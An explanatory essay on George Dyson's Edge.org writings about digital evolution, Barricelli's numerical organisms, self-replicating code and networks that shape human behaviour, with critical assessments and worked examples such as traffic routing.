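# George Dyson's Edge writings on digital evolution and machine intelligence

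## George Dyson, Edge.org and the ideas the essays assume

George Dyson is a historian of technology who published essays, talks and shorter pieces about computers and machine intelligence on Edge.org between 1997 and 2019. Two ideas recur in them. One is that computer code copies itself, spreads and changes in ways that resemble biological evolution. The other is that large networks of machines and people may come to control what people do, although nobody designed them to and nobody is in charge of them. Dyson came to both ideas more through history than engineering, so the essays draw on older writers and machines, and on a distinction between digital and analog computing that he uses in an unusual way.

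### Dyson's career and books

The World Economic Forum's profile, *George Dyson*, calls him an "independent historian of technology", and the Computer History Museum's *George Dyson* also lists him as a boat designer and builder. He never finished high school. In 2002–03 he was a visitor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, the research center whose early computer is central to his work. "I've never done science," he told a meeting of scientists and engineers in 2019, in a talk that Edge published as *AI That Evolves in the Wild*. He said that he goes into the past and finds stories that people forgot. In his first Edge essay on computing, *Darwin Among the Machines; or, The Origins of [Artificial] Life* (1997), he similarly introduced himself as an amateur whose misconceptions were sure to provoke the professionals.

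That self-description is a fair guide to how far readers can trust the essays. Dyson bases his claims about the 1940s and 1950s on letters, technical reports and engineers' recollections, but supports his claims about the present and the future mostly by analogy.

Three of his books matter here. *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997) is a history of computing and telecommunications that treats the growing network as something like a living mind. *Turing's Cathedral* (2012) tells how the mathematician John von Neumann and his engineers built the Princeton computer; Dyson calls it "a creation myth for the digital universe". *Analogia* (2020) is about technology that has moved beyond the reach of programming. The titles are easy to confuse because two of them are shared with shorter works. *Darwin Among the Machines* is also the name of a Victorian essay and of a 1997 Edge piece made up of excerpts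 from the book, and *Turing's Cathedral* is also the name of an Edge essay published seven years before the book.

### Edge and the Reality Club

Edge grew out of the Reality Club, an informal group that included the literary agent John Brockman and met from 1981 to 1996 in Chinese restaurants, artists' lofts and living rooms. Members presented their work knowing that the others would challenge it. By its own account, Edge launched in 1996 as the club's online version, with Brockman as publisher and editor. The site kept the name "Reality Club" as the heading for contributors' replies to an essay.

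Every year Brockman also asked the whole circle one Annual Question and published the answers. According to the Long Now Foundation, there were more than a hundred each time. The idea came from the artist James Lee Byars, who had planned to lock the hundred most brilliant minds in the world in a room and have them question one another. Byars telephoned his hundred candidates in 1971, and seventy of them hung up.

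By 2019 Edge held close to 10 million words from nearly 1,000 contributors, according to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2019) in *On Edge*. Kahneman also wrote that many of the talks were interviews from which the editors had removed the interviewer, so that they read like prepared lectures. An offhand remark in one of Dyson's spoken pieces can therefore look like a considered thesis on the page. Brockman picked the contributors, and the site described its contents as "speculative". Edge was not a scientific journal, and the main check on a claim was whatever the other contributors chose to say about it.

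In 2019, BuzzFeed News reviewed Edge's tax filings and found that the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had been by far its largest donor. His last recorded gift was in 2015.

Nautilus reported in *Edge.org* that Brockman announced in 2018 that Edge's Annual Question for that year, "What is the last question?", would be the final one. Edge kept publishing conversations for a few more years. The newest item in its index is dated 11 January 2023, but the one before it is dated 18 May 2021, so regular publication ended in 2021. The site is still readable. A copy of its page *Ask a SciFoo Question*, printed on 28 July 2026, carries a notice that the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, hosts Edge "in perpetuity".

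Dyson's contributions to Edge began in July 1997 with excerpts from *Darwin Among the Machines*, though some biographies, among them *George Dyson (science historian)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, date them from 1998. The table below takes its dates up to 2008 from the list of pieces on Edge's page *George Dyson* and leaves out his contributions on other subjects. Many of the definitions that follow come from two items in the table: the essay *Turing's Cathedral* (2005), which Dyson wrote after a visit to Google, and *The Third Law* (2019), a chapter from Brockman's collection *Possible Minds*.

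| Date | Piece | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| July 1997 | *Darwin Among the Machines; or, The Origins of [Artificial] Life* | Book excerpts on the origins of life and of lifelike code |
| June 1998 | *CODE* | Dialogue with Brockman on software |
| March 2005 | *The Gödel-to-Google Net* | Essay on the line from mathematical logic to search engines |
| October 2005 | *Turing's Cathedral* | Essay on Google as the possible seedbed of an AI |
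| October 2005 | *The Universal Library* | Essay on the digitizing of books |
| July 2008 | *Engineers' Dreams* | Short story about a search engine |
| March 2012 | *A Universe of Self-Replicating Code* | Talk on code as a population that multiplies |
| 2013 | Reply to the Annual Question | Answer to "What should we be worried about?" |
| 2015 | *Analog, the Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name* | Annual Question reply on machines that think |
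| January 2019 | *Childhood's End* | Essay on networks that control people with nobody in charge |
| February 2019 | *The Third Law* | Chapter on analog computing and three laws of AI |
| August 2019 | *AI That Evolves in the Wild* | Talk, followed by a discussion with scientists |

### Butler's evolving machines

The oldest idea in the essays comes from Samuel Butler, an English writer who was farming sheep in New Zealand when he sent "Darwin Among the Machines" to a Christchurch newspaper in 1863. Butler applied *On the Origin of Species*, published four years earlier, to machinery. He argued that machines descend from earlier machines with changes at each step, as the pocket watch descends from the bulky clocks of the Middle Ages. Machines cannot breed, but they already help to make other machines, and people do the rest. Each generation can regulate itself a little better than the last,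 and Butler expected this self-regulation to do for machines what intellect has done for people. He also saw more and more people spending their working lives tending machines. He concluded that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, well fed but under their control.

The tone is half comic (Butler ended by calling for the destruction of every machine), but he was also asking a serious question, which he spelled out in 1880 in a passage that Dyson quotes. If living things are only very complicated mechanisms, Butler asked, "why should not machines ultimately become as complicated as we are", or complicated enough to count as living? He added that people were doing their best to make them so.

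The argument has a gap. In Butler's account, people do all the selecting, keeping the designs that serve them and scrapping the rest. This makes people dependent on machines but not necessarily subordinate to them. Farmers spend their lives tending wheat, yet few would say that wheat controls them. Getting from Butler's conclusion to Dyson's requires something in the machine that multiplies and changes without a person choosing each step. Dyson finds it in the way modern computers store their instructions.

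### The Princeton machine and the stored program

In October 1945 von Neumann began looking for money to build an electronic computer at the Institute for Advanced Study. The Army, Navy and Air Force supported the project, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted calculations for nuclear weapons, soon became the main sponsor. The machine was running by 1951. According to the chief engineer, Julian Bigelow, it ran a thermonuclear calculation 24 hours a day for about 60 days that summer, with only about half a dozen errors.

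The machine's whole memory was a grid of 32 × 32 × 40 binary digits, or bits, a total of 40,960, or about 5 kilobytes. Each bit was a spot of electric charge on the face of one of 40 cathode-ray tubes. Each location in the grid held a string of 40 bits, one from each tube. To find a string, the machine used a numerical address, a pair of 5-bit numbers that gave its exact row and column. Five bits can count from 0 to 31, so the pair could specify any of 1,024 locations.

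Those 40 bits could be data, such as a temperature or a pressure, or instructions to the machine. Dyson calls data "numbers that mean things" and instructions "numbers that do things", and he credits von Neumann with breaking down the distinction between them. Whether the bits are data or instructions depends only on whether the machine is calculating with them or executing them at that moment. A program can therefore fetch one of its own instructions, add 1 to the address inside it and put it back, so that the instruction then acts on the next number in a list. It can also copy a block of instructions to another part of the memory, just as it would copy a table of figures.

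A machine that works like this is called a stored-program computer. Its instructions are numbers in memory, where they can reproduce and vary, and this gives Dyson a mechanism for evolution that Butler lacked. In 1953 the mathematician Nils Barricelli began using the Princeton machine to see whether numbers would evolve.

Von Neumann deserves only part of the credit for the stored-program computer. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that reads its instructions and its data from the same tape, and Dyson says that Turing formalized the idea and von Neumann delivered it. Engineers had stored-program machines working at Manchester in 1948 and at Cambridge in 1949, before the Princeton computer ran. The Princeton computer matters so much to Dyson because its design was widely copied and because Barricelli did his work on it.

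### Digital, analog and neural

The Princeton machine was digital. Digital computing works step by step on discrete symbols, such as strings of 0s and 1s, while analog computing works with continuously varying quantities, such as voltage. In *The Third Law*, Dyson illustrates the difference with the task of finding the middle of a road. The digital way is to measure the width and divide by two. If the tape is marked in centimeters and the road measures 731 centimeters, the middle is 365.5 centimeters from either edge, but this answer is only as precise as the marks on the tape. The analog way is to cut a piece of string to the width of the road and fold it in half. The fold marks the middle without any numbers or rounding, though a real string stretches and has some thickness where it folds.

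Dyson concedes that the line between analog and digital is not precise. A tree responds continuously to light and water, but it also records each year as a separate ring.

Dyson also uses "analog" in a second sense, and much of the later argument depends on it. In analog computing, he writes, "complexity resides in network topology, not in code." The system's behavior comes from what is connected to what, and there is no program to read or edit. This is separate from whether the signals are continuous, so a system with discrete signals can still be analog in the second sense. The computer designer W. Daniel Hillis raised this distinction with Dyson in the August 2019 discussion, complaining that several separate questions "get mixed up" in talk of digital and analog.

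Neural networks are the obvious example. A neural network is a system of many connected units. Each unit adds up its incoming signals, weighted by the strength of each connection, and passes on a result. A training procedure adjusts these strengths over many examples until the outputs fit the data, without anyone writing down the rule that the whole network follows. As Dyson notes, most neural networks so far have been simulated on digital computers. The arithmetic in these simulations is digital, but the network's behavior still comes from its connections.

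### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Even a thermostat has control in this sense, because it measures the temperature, compares it with a target and acts to close the gap. The historian of science Peter Galison pointed out in the same 2019 discussion that Wiener went further and tried to build circuits that would have something like a purpose, because he thought purpose was nothing more than this kind of control.

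Dyson dates Wiener's warnings about control systems beyond human control to 1949. That year, Wiener drafted an essay for *The New York Times*, which the paper did not print until 2013. In it, he located the danger in machines that learn, writing that any independence people give such a machine also allows it to go against their wishes.

Wiener's fear looked misplaced at the time because the first stored-program computers, then just coming into use, did nothing without detailed orders from a programmer. Dyson thinks this reassurance held only because control lay in the code, where programmers could reach it. If control now lies in networks that nobody programs as a whole, Wiener's question is open again. In August 2019, the art historian Caroline Jones asked Dyson whether he was recommending faith in the kindness of AI. He said no, and that he was "more suspicious than Norbert Wiener". Wiener,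 by Dyson's account, had worried about what would happen if people handed this power to the corporations.

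## 1997 to 2012: software described as an evolving form of life

### Barricelli's numbers

Barricelli, who was Italian-Norwegian, experimented on numbers because he thought bacteria and viruses made poor test subjects. Nobody could be sure what had caused them to change, while numbers in a computer could change only in ways the experimenter allowed.

Barricelli also doubted that Darwin's mechanism was enough. In his first report, published in Italian in 1954 and in English only in 2026, as *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*, he argued that mutation and selection alone cannot start a process like biological evolution. He explained his reasoning most clearly in a 1962 paper, *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories*. Most genes, he wrote, occur in only two forms, so selection acting on a single gene can only pick the better of the two. If *n* such genes join into one organism, the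 organism can take 2ⁿ forms, which is 1,024 for ten genes and about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

This joining is symbiogenesis, the lasting merger of simpler organisms into more complex ones. The Russian botanist Konstantin Merezhkovsky proposed it in 1909, and most Western biologists ignored or dismissed it until Lynn Margulis made it respectable decades later. Barricelli used the term "symbioorganism" for any self-reproducing structure formed from several self-reproducing parts.

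His world, as Dyson describes it, was a ring of 512 cells in the Princeton machine's memory, each holding a number or nothing. He drew the starting numbers from a shuffled pack of playing cards. The rules then turned each row of numbers into the next, and Barricelli chose them so that a number could multiply only with the help of a different number. The 1962 paper gives a version simple enough to work by hand:

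- A number *n* moves *n* squares into the next row, to the right if it is positive and to the left if it is negative.
- If a different number *m* occupied that square in the current row, a second copy of *n* goes *m* squares from where *n* started.
- If two different numbers land on the same square, the square stays empty. If two equal numbers do, one remains.

A 1 by itself moves one square to the right in every generation and never multiplies. But suppose there is a 1 on square 10 and a −1 on square 11. The 1 moves to square 11, and because the −1 was there, a second 1 appears on square 9, one square to the left of where the first 1 started. The −1 moves to square 10, and because the 1 was there, a second −1 appears on square 12, one square to the right of where the first −1 started. One pair has become two, and the same steps then give three.

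| Generation | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 1 | −1 | | |
| 1 | | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

This pair appeared in one of Barricelli's own runs, which he started by tossing coins, and so did a parasite, the sequence 1, −2, 1, 1, −2 and a blank. Alone, the parasite lost its numbers one by one until none were left. When it was next to the pair, it multiplied and the pair gradually disappeared.

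To produce evolution, Barricelli added mutation rules, which put a new number in some of the squares where different numbers collided. He ran the experiments in 1953, 1954 and 1956, some for more than 5,000 generations. Damaged patterns often repaired themselves with help from their neighbors, and patterns that met could exchange numbers, much as sexual reproduction mixes genes. Most of the new varieties that spread came from these exchanges rather than from mutation.

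Single-number parasites overwhelmed the more complex patterns in Barricelli's runs until he changed the rules so that the parasites could reproduce only once per generation. Then, within a few hundred generations, one primitive variety would fill the whole ring. Different numbers stopped colliding, so there were no new mutations and evolution stopped. Changing the mutation rule did not help, and sometimes left the whole ring in disorder. Barricelli finally solved the problem by using different mutation rules in different parts of the ring, running several rings at once, and swapping stretches of 50 to 100 numbers between them every 200 or 500 generations.

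The best evidence that something had evolved comes from a contest between two patterns from the same experiment. Barricelli put a pattern from generation 1,800 on a ring with one from generation 5,000, and the earlier pattern disappeared within 27 generations. The contest used the rules under which both had evolved, so it tested only how well they had adapted to those rules. Barricelli admitted that he did not fully understand why his remedies had worked, and that later attempts usually failed unless he returned to the same combination of rules.

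In *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Barricelli's system and again saw scattered numbers organize themselves into dense, repeating patterns. They wrote that Barricelli had lacked the resources to verify the lifelike properties rigorously, and they proposed a test of self-repair but did not run it. A related paper, *Symbiogenesis*, goes further and concludes that interaction between numbers both starts self-copying structures and keeps evolution going. The first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to accept without qualification because Barricelli had to arrange so much by hand to keep his rings from stagnating.

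### A board game, and the question of life

At first, Barricelli's numbers only copied themselves. In 1959 he began using an IBM 704 to interpret them as instructions for playing Tac-Tix, a simple game on a 6-by-6 board, and success in the game determined which patterns reproduced. Dyson quotes Barricelli's estimate that the patterns might need 10,000 generations, or about 80 hours of machine time, to play as well as a human beginner does in the first few games. The run that Barricelli reported lasted 2,300 generations and produced a small improvement. In 1963, on the Atlas computer at Manchester, the patterns briefly reached beginner's level but got no further, which he blamed on limits to the program's size and running time.

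The playing was poor, but Dyson cares more that a string of numbers now specified something other than itself, a move in a game, much as a string of DNA specifies a protein.

Barricelli wrote in 1962 that the numbers "are not living" in the usual sense of the word, and he warned readers against taking his biological terms literally. *Creative Evolution*, an essay about him in Cabinet magazine, nevertheless says he regarded them as "true organisms". The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Barricelli also denied that the numbers were mere models of life. He saw them as one class of self-reproducing structure and suspected that living things were another. He thought it pointless to ask whether the numbers were alive until somebody had defined "living".

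### Code as DNA

Ordinary software does not form by itself, unlike Barricelli's patterns, which did so on a ring built for the purpose. Dyson needed another idea to connect the two, and he took it from his father, the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had proposed that life began twice.

The proposal depends on a distinction between replication, which makes an exact copy, and reproduction, which makes a similar one. Only molecules replicate, whereas cells reproduce. Freeman Dyson suggested that the first living things had metabolism but no replication. They were collections of molecules that sustained one another's reactions and reproduced haphazardly. Replicating molecules came later, perhaps as parasites on these collections. In his toy mathematical model, several thousand molecular units could pass from disorder to order with reasonable probability. His main evidence was that every organism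 today still has two parts, proteins that carry out metabolism and nucleic acids that carry the instructions. George Dyson conceded that the hypothesis might be wrong about the origin of life, but thought it deserved "a second chance" with machines. Computers and the power that runs them would be the metabolism, and code would be the replicator that infects it.

Dyson himself raised the objection that software cannot be evolving as organisms do, because people design and copy it. He replied that a program corresponds to a molecule of DNA, not to an organism. DNA cannot copy itself unaided either; it needs a cell. On this view, a program's need for people and hardware as hosts makes it more like DNA.

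The reply answers the half of the objection about copying, but it is less effective against the other half, because mutations in DNA happen without regard to their effects, while programmers change programs to get particular results. Dyson's own history of software shows the difficulty. He treats the joining of basic instructions into subroutines, and of subroutines into languages and operating systems, as symbiogenesis. But he also records that IBM's OS/360, one of the most successful of these systems, took five thousand programmer-years to write and debug. He says the two-origins hypothesis predicts self-copying code on a growing electronic metabolism, but this is a weak prediction, since engineers built computers to run and copy code.

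Talbott (2007), in *Ghosts in the Evolutionary Machinery*, attacked the idea of digital organisms because they have no bodies. He was writing about later laboratory experiments and did not name Dyson. He argued that a researcher could do all the calculations on a blackboard, and nobody would claim to have learned how chalk evolves. This is a fair point about Barricelli's ring, as the small table above illustrates. It matters less to Dyson's version, which places the body outside the code, in machines that use electricity and the people who buy them.

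### Microsoft and the many-celled operating system

In June 1998 the US government was suing Microsoft for combining a web browser with Windows. In *Code* (1998), a dialogue by Brockman, Dyson and colleagues, Dyson said that people were worrying about the wrong thing. He estimated that Windows ran on 80 to 90 percent of chips, and said that with the browser built in, those copies would also communicate with each other, like the cells of a metazoan, a many-celled animal. He called the analogy "highly tenuous" and said it described "just the beginnings of something".

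Dyson argued that software improves because Microsoft's divisions write a great deal of code, products that do not sell disappear, and people reproduce or imitate the rest. He thought large systems grow by absorbing smaller ones that already work, since nobody could write something as complicated as Windows 95 from scratch. When he presented this view at Microsoft, some of the programmers took it as a criticism of their work. His main example, the browser, fitted the argument badly. He compared it to a free-living organism that a cell had swallowed, but admitted that Microsoft had imitated its rival Netscape's browser rather than absorbing it.

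Another example from the dialogue is wrong. Dyson called Barricelli's experiments a "much deeper secret" at the Institute than the hydrogen bomb calculations and said that no one had dared draw attention to them. But Barricelli had published them in 1954, with the Institute's address under his name. Few people read the paper, but it was not secret.

Dyson thought that regulation usually runs "about ten years behind". He argued that breaking up Microsoft would impose a larger government structure on it, so "the cure is worse than the disease". He still wanted tough lawyers to pursue the many smaller cases in which Microsoft had thrown its weight around, but to leave alone the question of where an operating system ends. Yet he considered Microsoft's power more serious than an oil monopoly and worried that the world was losing its variety of operating systems. It is hard to see how these smaller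 cases would have addressed either concern.

J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist who had worked on chaos and the origin of life, answered in *Code II* (1998), his exchange with Simonyi. He did not find the comparison of cells and operating systems far-fetched, but he said it broke down because new software comes from "conscious design" and not from random variation. A few messages later he decided that ownership was the more important difference. The code that cells use to replicate is in effect in the public domain, and no outside body profits when a cell divides, whereas the owner of Windows profited from its replication. Farmer described this as control of "society's replication machinery for ideas" and thought it too dangerous to leave to a private company. Government might be inept, he argued, but it was at least subject to democratic checks. Like Dyson, he doubted that breaking up Microsoft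 was the right answer, and he wanted it regulated as telephone companies were.

Charles Simonyi, Microsoft's chief architect, replied that customers could leave. He argued that they paid once for a copy that nobody could shut off, and that Windows 98 would be obsolete in a few years and replaced by a better product from Microsoft or a competitor. He considered the pull of a large network just another name for customer satisfaction. Farmer answered that he was stuck with Windows for some tasks because the only terminal program that was fast enough ran on it. Running on Windows did not make the program better, but its makers did not think smaller systems were worth the trouble. Simonyi's argument shows that no product is permanent, but not that leaving is easy, and eventual replacement does not help a customer whose alternatives disappear while the monopoly lasts.

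### "Not a metaphor"

By March 2012 the earlier caution was gone, and Brockman wrote in his introduction to Dyson's *A Universe of Self-Replicating Code* (2012) that the analogy with organisms was "no longer highly tenuous". Dyson told his audience that the digital universe is "not a metaphor", although people who talk about it think they are using one. He said that people had created a universe of numbers "with a life of their own" in 1945, and that it was growing by five trillion bits per second.

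In 2005 Dyson visited the basement storeroom where engineers had begun building the Princeton computer and found that it had become the Institute's main server room. One expensive machine there was used only to scan incoming data for self-replicating code, to protect the Institute from the kind of thing Barricelli had tried to create.

Dyson mixes two claims in the talk. It is literally true that computers hold and copy enormous numbers of bits, and that some viruses spread without their victims' consent. His claim that the whole body of code has a life of its own is much larger, and a count of bits does not support it, since most copies exist because somebody wanted them. His example of cookies is weaker still. He described them as strings of code that "go out and gather" information, but a cookie is text that a website stores in a browser and later reads back, and it does not run or copy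 itself.

Dyson's "best example" was the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points in the afternoon. CNN Money reported in *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) that the fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value. Dyson said the money had vanished "in milliseconds" and that "nobody knows what happened, or most of us don't know".

Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, had published an explanation of the flash crash almost eighteen months before he spoke. A large investor wanted to protect its holdings by selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of a stock index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, it used a program that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed. High-frequency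 traders and others absorbed the first orders. Trading volume rose, so the program sold more. Buyers became scarce in the futures market and then in individual stocks. The program finished in about 20 minutes. The same investor had earlier made a sale of the same size partly by hand, taking price into account, and it took more than five hours.

This explanation is incomplete. Bart Chilton, a futures commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit", since bad news from Europe had already made the markets nervous. The contracts also made up less than 9 percent of trading while the program ran, so the program could not have caused the collapse alone. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with adding to the pressure that day by placing large sell orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing such orders.

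Dyson was right that trading programs in the flash crash interacted faster than people could follow, with a result nobody intended. Some of the trading took place in fractions of a second, though the crash itself took minutes. But no code reproduced or mutated. People had written the selling program, and it followed its instructions. The flash crash is therefore a poor example of evolution, though it is a good example of what worried Norbert Wiener, a control system getting out of hand.

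### Programs that copy themselves and programs that improve

Better evidence for Dyson came later. In late 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, and several colleagues began to test whether self-copying programs could arise from random code. He describes the experiment in Nautilus's *In the Beginning, There Was Computation* (2024). They filled thousands of "tapes", each 64 bytes long, with random values. Only seven of the 256 possible byte values were instructions in the simple language they used, so about 2.7 percent of the bytes were instructions. The computer then repeatedly picked two tapes at random, joined them end to end, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and separated the halves.

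Almost nothing happened for the first few million interactions. Then tapes appeared that copied themselves onto others, and they took over. The number of operations in each interaction rose from a few to thousands. The same thing happened even when the researchers switched off random mutation. Agüera y Arcas explains this much as Barricelli did, saying that short pieces of code, which copied imperfectly, combined into longer ones that copied well. Ashford and colleagues also found the parallel close, except that Barricelli's rules governed the copying directly, while these programs had to arrive at a way of copying.

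Earlier experiments had started with replication already built in. In a system called Tierra, for example, the biologist Thomas Ray wrote one self-copying program and let tens of thousands of varieties evolve from it. The physicist Sean Carroll, in *Blaise Agüera y Arcas on the Emergence of Replication and Computation*, stressed that nobody put replication in by hand in the newer work. So code can begin to reproduce and grow more complex without anyone designing each program, although people still designed the language and the rules for pairing tapes.

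Agüera y Arcas points out, however, that engineers of commercial software avoid self-modifying code because it is hard to understand and debug, and that apps do not produce new versions of themselves. He says the combination of people and technology is what reproduces and evolves. This is close to what Dyson said in 1997 about software and its hosts, and more modest than Dyson's 2012 claim.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, falls between the random tapes and ordinary engineering. A person supplies a starting program and a test for scoring it. A language model proposes changes to the program, and the system runs and scores each changed version, then gives the best ones back to the model for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a method of multiplying certain 4-by-4 grids of numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method had needed 49. It also sped up part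 of the code that Google uses to train its language models.

AlphaEvolve's changes are not random, because the model learned from a great deal of code that people wrote, but no person designs each change. Farmer's first objection therefore accurately describes Windows in 1998 but no longer describes a general difference between software and living things. The objection was never quite decisive, since selection can work on deliberate variations as well as accidental ones. All that remains of it is that people still choose the test and so decide what counts as an improvement, whereas a pattern in Barricelli's ring only had to survive.

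Farmer's second objection, which he came to think more important, is as strong as it was when he made it. Bacteria use DNA without paying anyone, whereas AlphaEvolve runs on a company's models and computers. When it improves the code that trains those models, the company benefits first.

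## 2005 to 2019: from Google to "Childhood's End" and analog computing

### Finding things by content

Dyson began writing about Google in March 2005, twenty years before AlphaEvolve. The playwright Richard Foreman had complained on Edge that instant access to information was turning people into "pancake people", spread wide and thin, and asked whether computers could be programmed to make fruitful mistakes. Dyson replied in *The Gödel-to-Google Net* that he thought they could. Edge ran the exchange as Foreman and Dyson's *The Pancake People, or, "The Gods Are Pounding My Head"* (2005). Turing had argued that an infallible machine could not be intelligent, and in 1949 he gave the Manchester computer a random number generator driven by electronic noise so that it could guess. Most of Dyson's reply is about how machines find things.

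Every instruction in the Princeton machine depended on a numerical address. In *Turing's Cathedral*, Dyson gives the form of these instructions as "DO THIS with what you find HERE and go THERE with the result." One wrong bit in the address sends the machine to the wrong place. Living cells have no addresses, and the machinery that builds a protein uses whichever molecule of the right shape drifts into it. The instruction is to do something with "the next copy of THAT which comes along". Dyson calls this template-based addressing, and it is robust because another copy can replace a damaged one.

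He took a second idea from von Neumann, who concluded near the end of his life that the brain's code is statistical, with meaning carried by how often pulses occur rather than by the exact position of each one. Suppose a nerve signals the number 50 by firing 50 times in a second. If one pulse goes missing, the message becomes 49. A computer stores 50 in binary as 110010, and changing the first 1 to 0 turns it into 18.

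Dyson saw both ideas at work in Google. People typed in words and got matching pages without knowing which machine held them, and the order of the results depended on what linked to what and how often. He therefore described the search engine as a new layer, addressed by content, on top of von Neumann's machine. He expected programs to use this layer next, finding and acting on one another without anyone specifying where or when. One of his hosts at Google told him the company was scanning books "to be read by an AI".

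The layer was real, but Dyson made too much of it. A search engine looks up each word in an index that lists the numerical locations of the pages containing it. Dyson nevertheless insisted that Google's likeness to living things was more than an analogy, because Google was already linking gene sequences to protein structures. This shows only that a search engine can be useful to biologists. Language models later provided a better example, because most of them choose the next word by comparing the current position in a text with earlier ones and drawing most heavily on those whose content fits best.

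The AI researcher Roger Schank, replying in the same exchange, pointed out that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* also helps people find answers to questions, and nobody calls it intelligent. He also challenged Dyson's statement that Turing had proved that computers can answer "most" clearly stated questions. Schank was right on this second point, because Turing proved that there are some that no computer can answer, but not what share computers can answer.

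Dyson himself raised another difficulty that November. In his essays on Google, he had quoted the statistician I. J. Good's remark that a large enough random machine would contain every network anyone could need, and had suggested that the answers were already there before anyone asked the questions. *The Universal Library* (2005) considers a library of all possible books. To find one book there, a reader would have to specify its entire text, because the library also contains every false version. Search works in real libraries because authors have already chosen which texts to write, and Dyson ended by saying that authors are still needed.

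### Analog structures on digital hardware

The word "analog" became central in a short story, *Engineers' Dreams* (2008). Stewart Brand, who introduced it, said that fiction magazines had found it too technical and technical magazines would not print fiction. The story's hero, Ed, is a 68-year-old engineer who worked on SAGE, the American air defense network of the 1950s. Google hires him to balance the work of its data centers. He notices that the system copies data that people often search for together, placing the copies physically close to each other, and he decides that Google is "more than a map".

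Then overload alarms go off. Ed connects an old analog oscilloscope and finds slow waves, 13 cycles a second, in a network whose parts run at billions of cycles a second. He wonders whether the digital machinery has become a base on which "new, analog structures were starting to grow". He saw the same rhythm in 1965 in a laboratory that recorded the sleep of newborn babies. The story ends with his idea that machines will dream before they think.

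This is fiction, but slow waves in a fast network are plausible. Suppose two data centers report how busy they are once a second, and every new job goes to the one that was less busy at the last report. All the jobs go to one center until the next report, and then all go to the other. The load swings back and forth, although no line of code describes this pattern. Dyson's general point holds here because the pattern comes from the connections and the delays. Nothing about it suggests dreaming, and an engineer could stop it by distributing the jobs more evenly.

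Dyson stated the idea as a thesis in his 2015 answer to the Annual Question, *Analog, the Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name*. He wrote that no single deterministic machine will ever think as people do, because thinking requires the ability to make mistakes and abandon logic. A deterministic machine always does the same thing from the same starting point. But he made an exception for "non-deterministic networks of deterministic machines". Such networks are easy to build. If one computer sends an order to double a $100 balance and another sends an order to add $10, the balance becomes $210 or $220, depending on which order arrives first.

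But this kind of unpredictability is easy to produce, and there is no obvious reason thought should need it. A single computer can also vary its answers by using random-looking numbers from a formula. Most chatbots choose their words this way. If an engineer fixes the starting number and the order of the arithmetic, the chatbot gives the same answer every time, and the answer is no less intelligent.

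In his 2015 answer, Dyson also argued that being able to change an instruction with one click helps evolution from one generation to the next but is a "crippling handicap" in controlling behavior from moment to moment. He concluded that people should worry less about control by digital computers and more about control by analog ones.

### "No one is at the controls"

*Childhood's End* (2019) presents this worry as a short history. At first, programmers wrote the instructions, so they controlled the machines. Then computers multiplied until people could no longer write instructions fast enough. Code began to copy itself, machines began to instruct other machines, and a few people and companies made vast fortunes. Dyson writes that most people now spend most of their time following instructions from computers.

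Dyson describes a search company that starts with a model of human knowledge, another company with a model of road traffic, and a third with a model of who knows whom. He argues that people use these models so much that the models become what they represented. The search engine "is human knowledge", the social network "is the social graph", and a traffic map controls the traffic once enough drivers use it, "with no central model except the traffic itself". These systems run on digital computers, but Dyson says that they operate as analog computers on a global scale because they respond to flows of bits and not to particular strings. He also says that "no one is at the controls" of these systems.

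Some of the three examples are better than others. Friends who leave a social network are still friends, and plenty of knowledge has never been on the web. Dyson's account of how the social network grew is also doubtful. In *The Third Law*, he imagines someone at a small college passing out copies of a simple program, "hosted locally", because a central database would be too much work. He appears to be describing Facebook, but Facebook began as an ordinary website that stored its users' profiles on its own servers.

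Traffic is his best case, and a small example shows why. Suppose 1,000 drivers can take road A or road B to the same town. Road A takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it, or 10 + *a*/100. Road B takes 15 + *b*/100. If everyone took A, the trip would last 20 minutes while B stood empty at 15, so drivers who could see live times would start to switch. They would stop when the times were equal:

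10 + *a*/100 = 15 + (1,000 − *a*)/100

This gives 750 drivers on A and 250 on B, and everyone takes 17.5 minutes, without anyone having set the split or needing to know it.

Suppose the map's owner adds 2 minutes to the time displayed for A. Drivers switch to B until the map shows 18.5 minutes for both roads, which happens after 100 have moved.

| | Drivers on A | Drivers on B | Real minutes on A | Real minutes on B | Average |
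|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate map | 750 | 250 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 2 minutes added to A | 650 | 350 | 16.5 | 18.5 | 17.2 |

The average trip is now shorter. But by changing one number, the owner has made the trip a minute longer for each of the 350 drivers on B so that it can be a minute shorter for each of the 650 on A.

The first result supports Dyson, and a simulation in *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) produced a similar one. Travel times on different routes converged as more drivers used routing apps, and balanced when about 17 percent did. Real services may not balance traffic this well. In another simulation, *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024), heavy use of navigation services also led to a result nobody would have chosen, with traffic pushed onto fewer roads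 and the savings in carbon dioxide reduced or eliminated.

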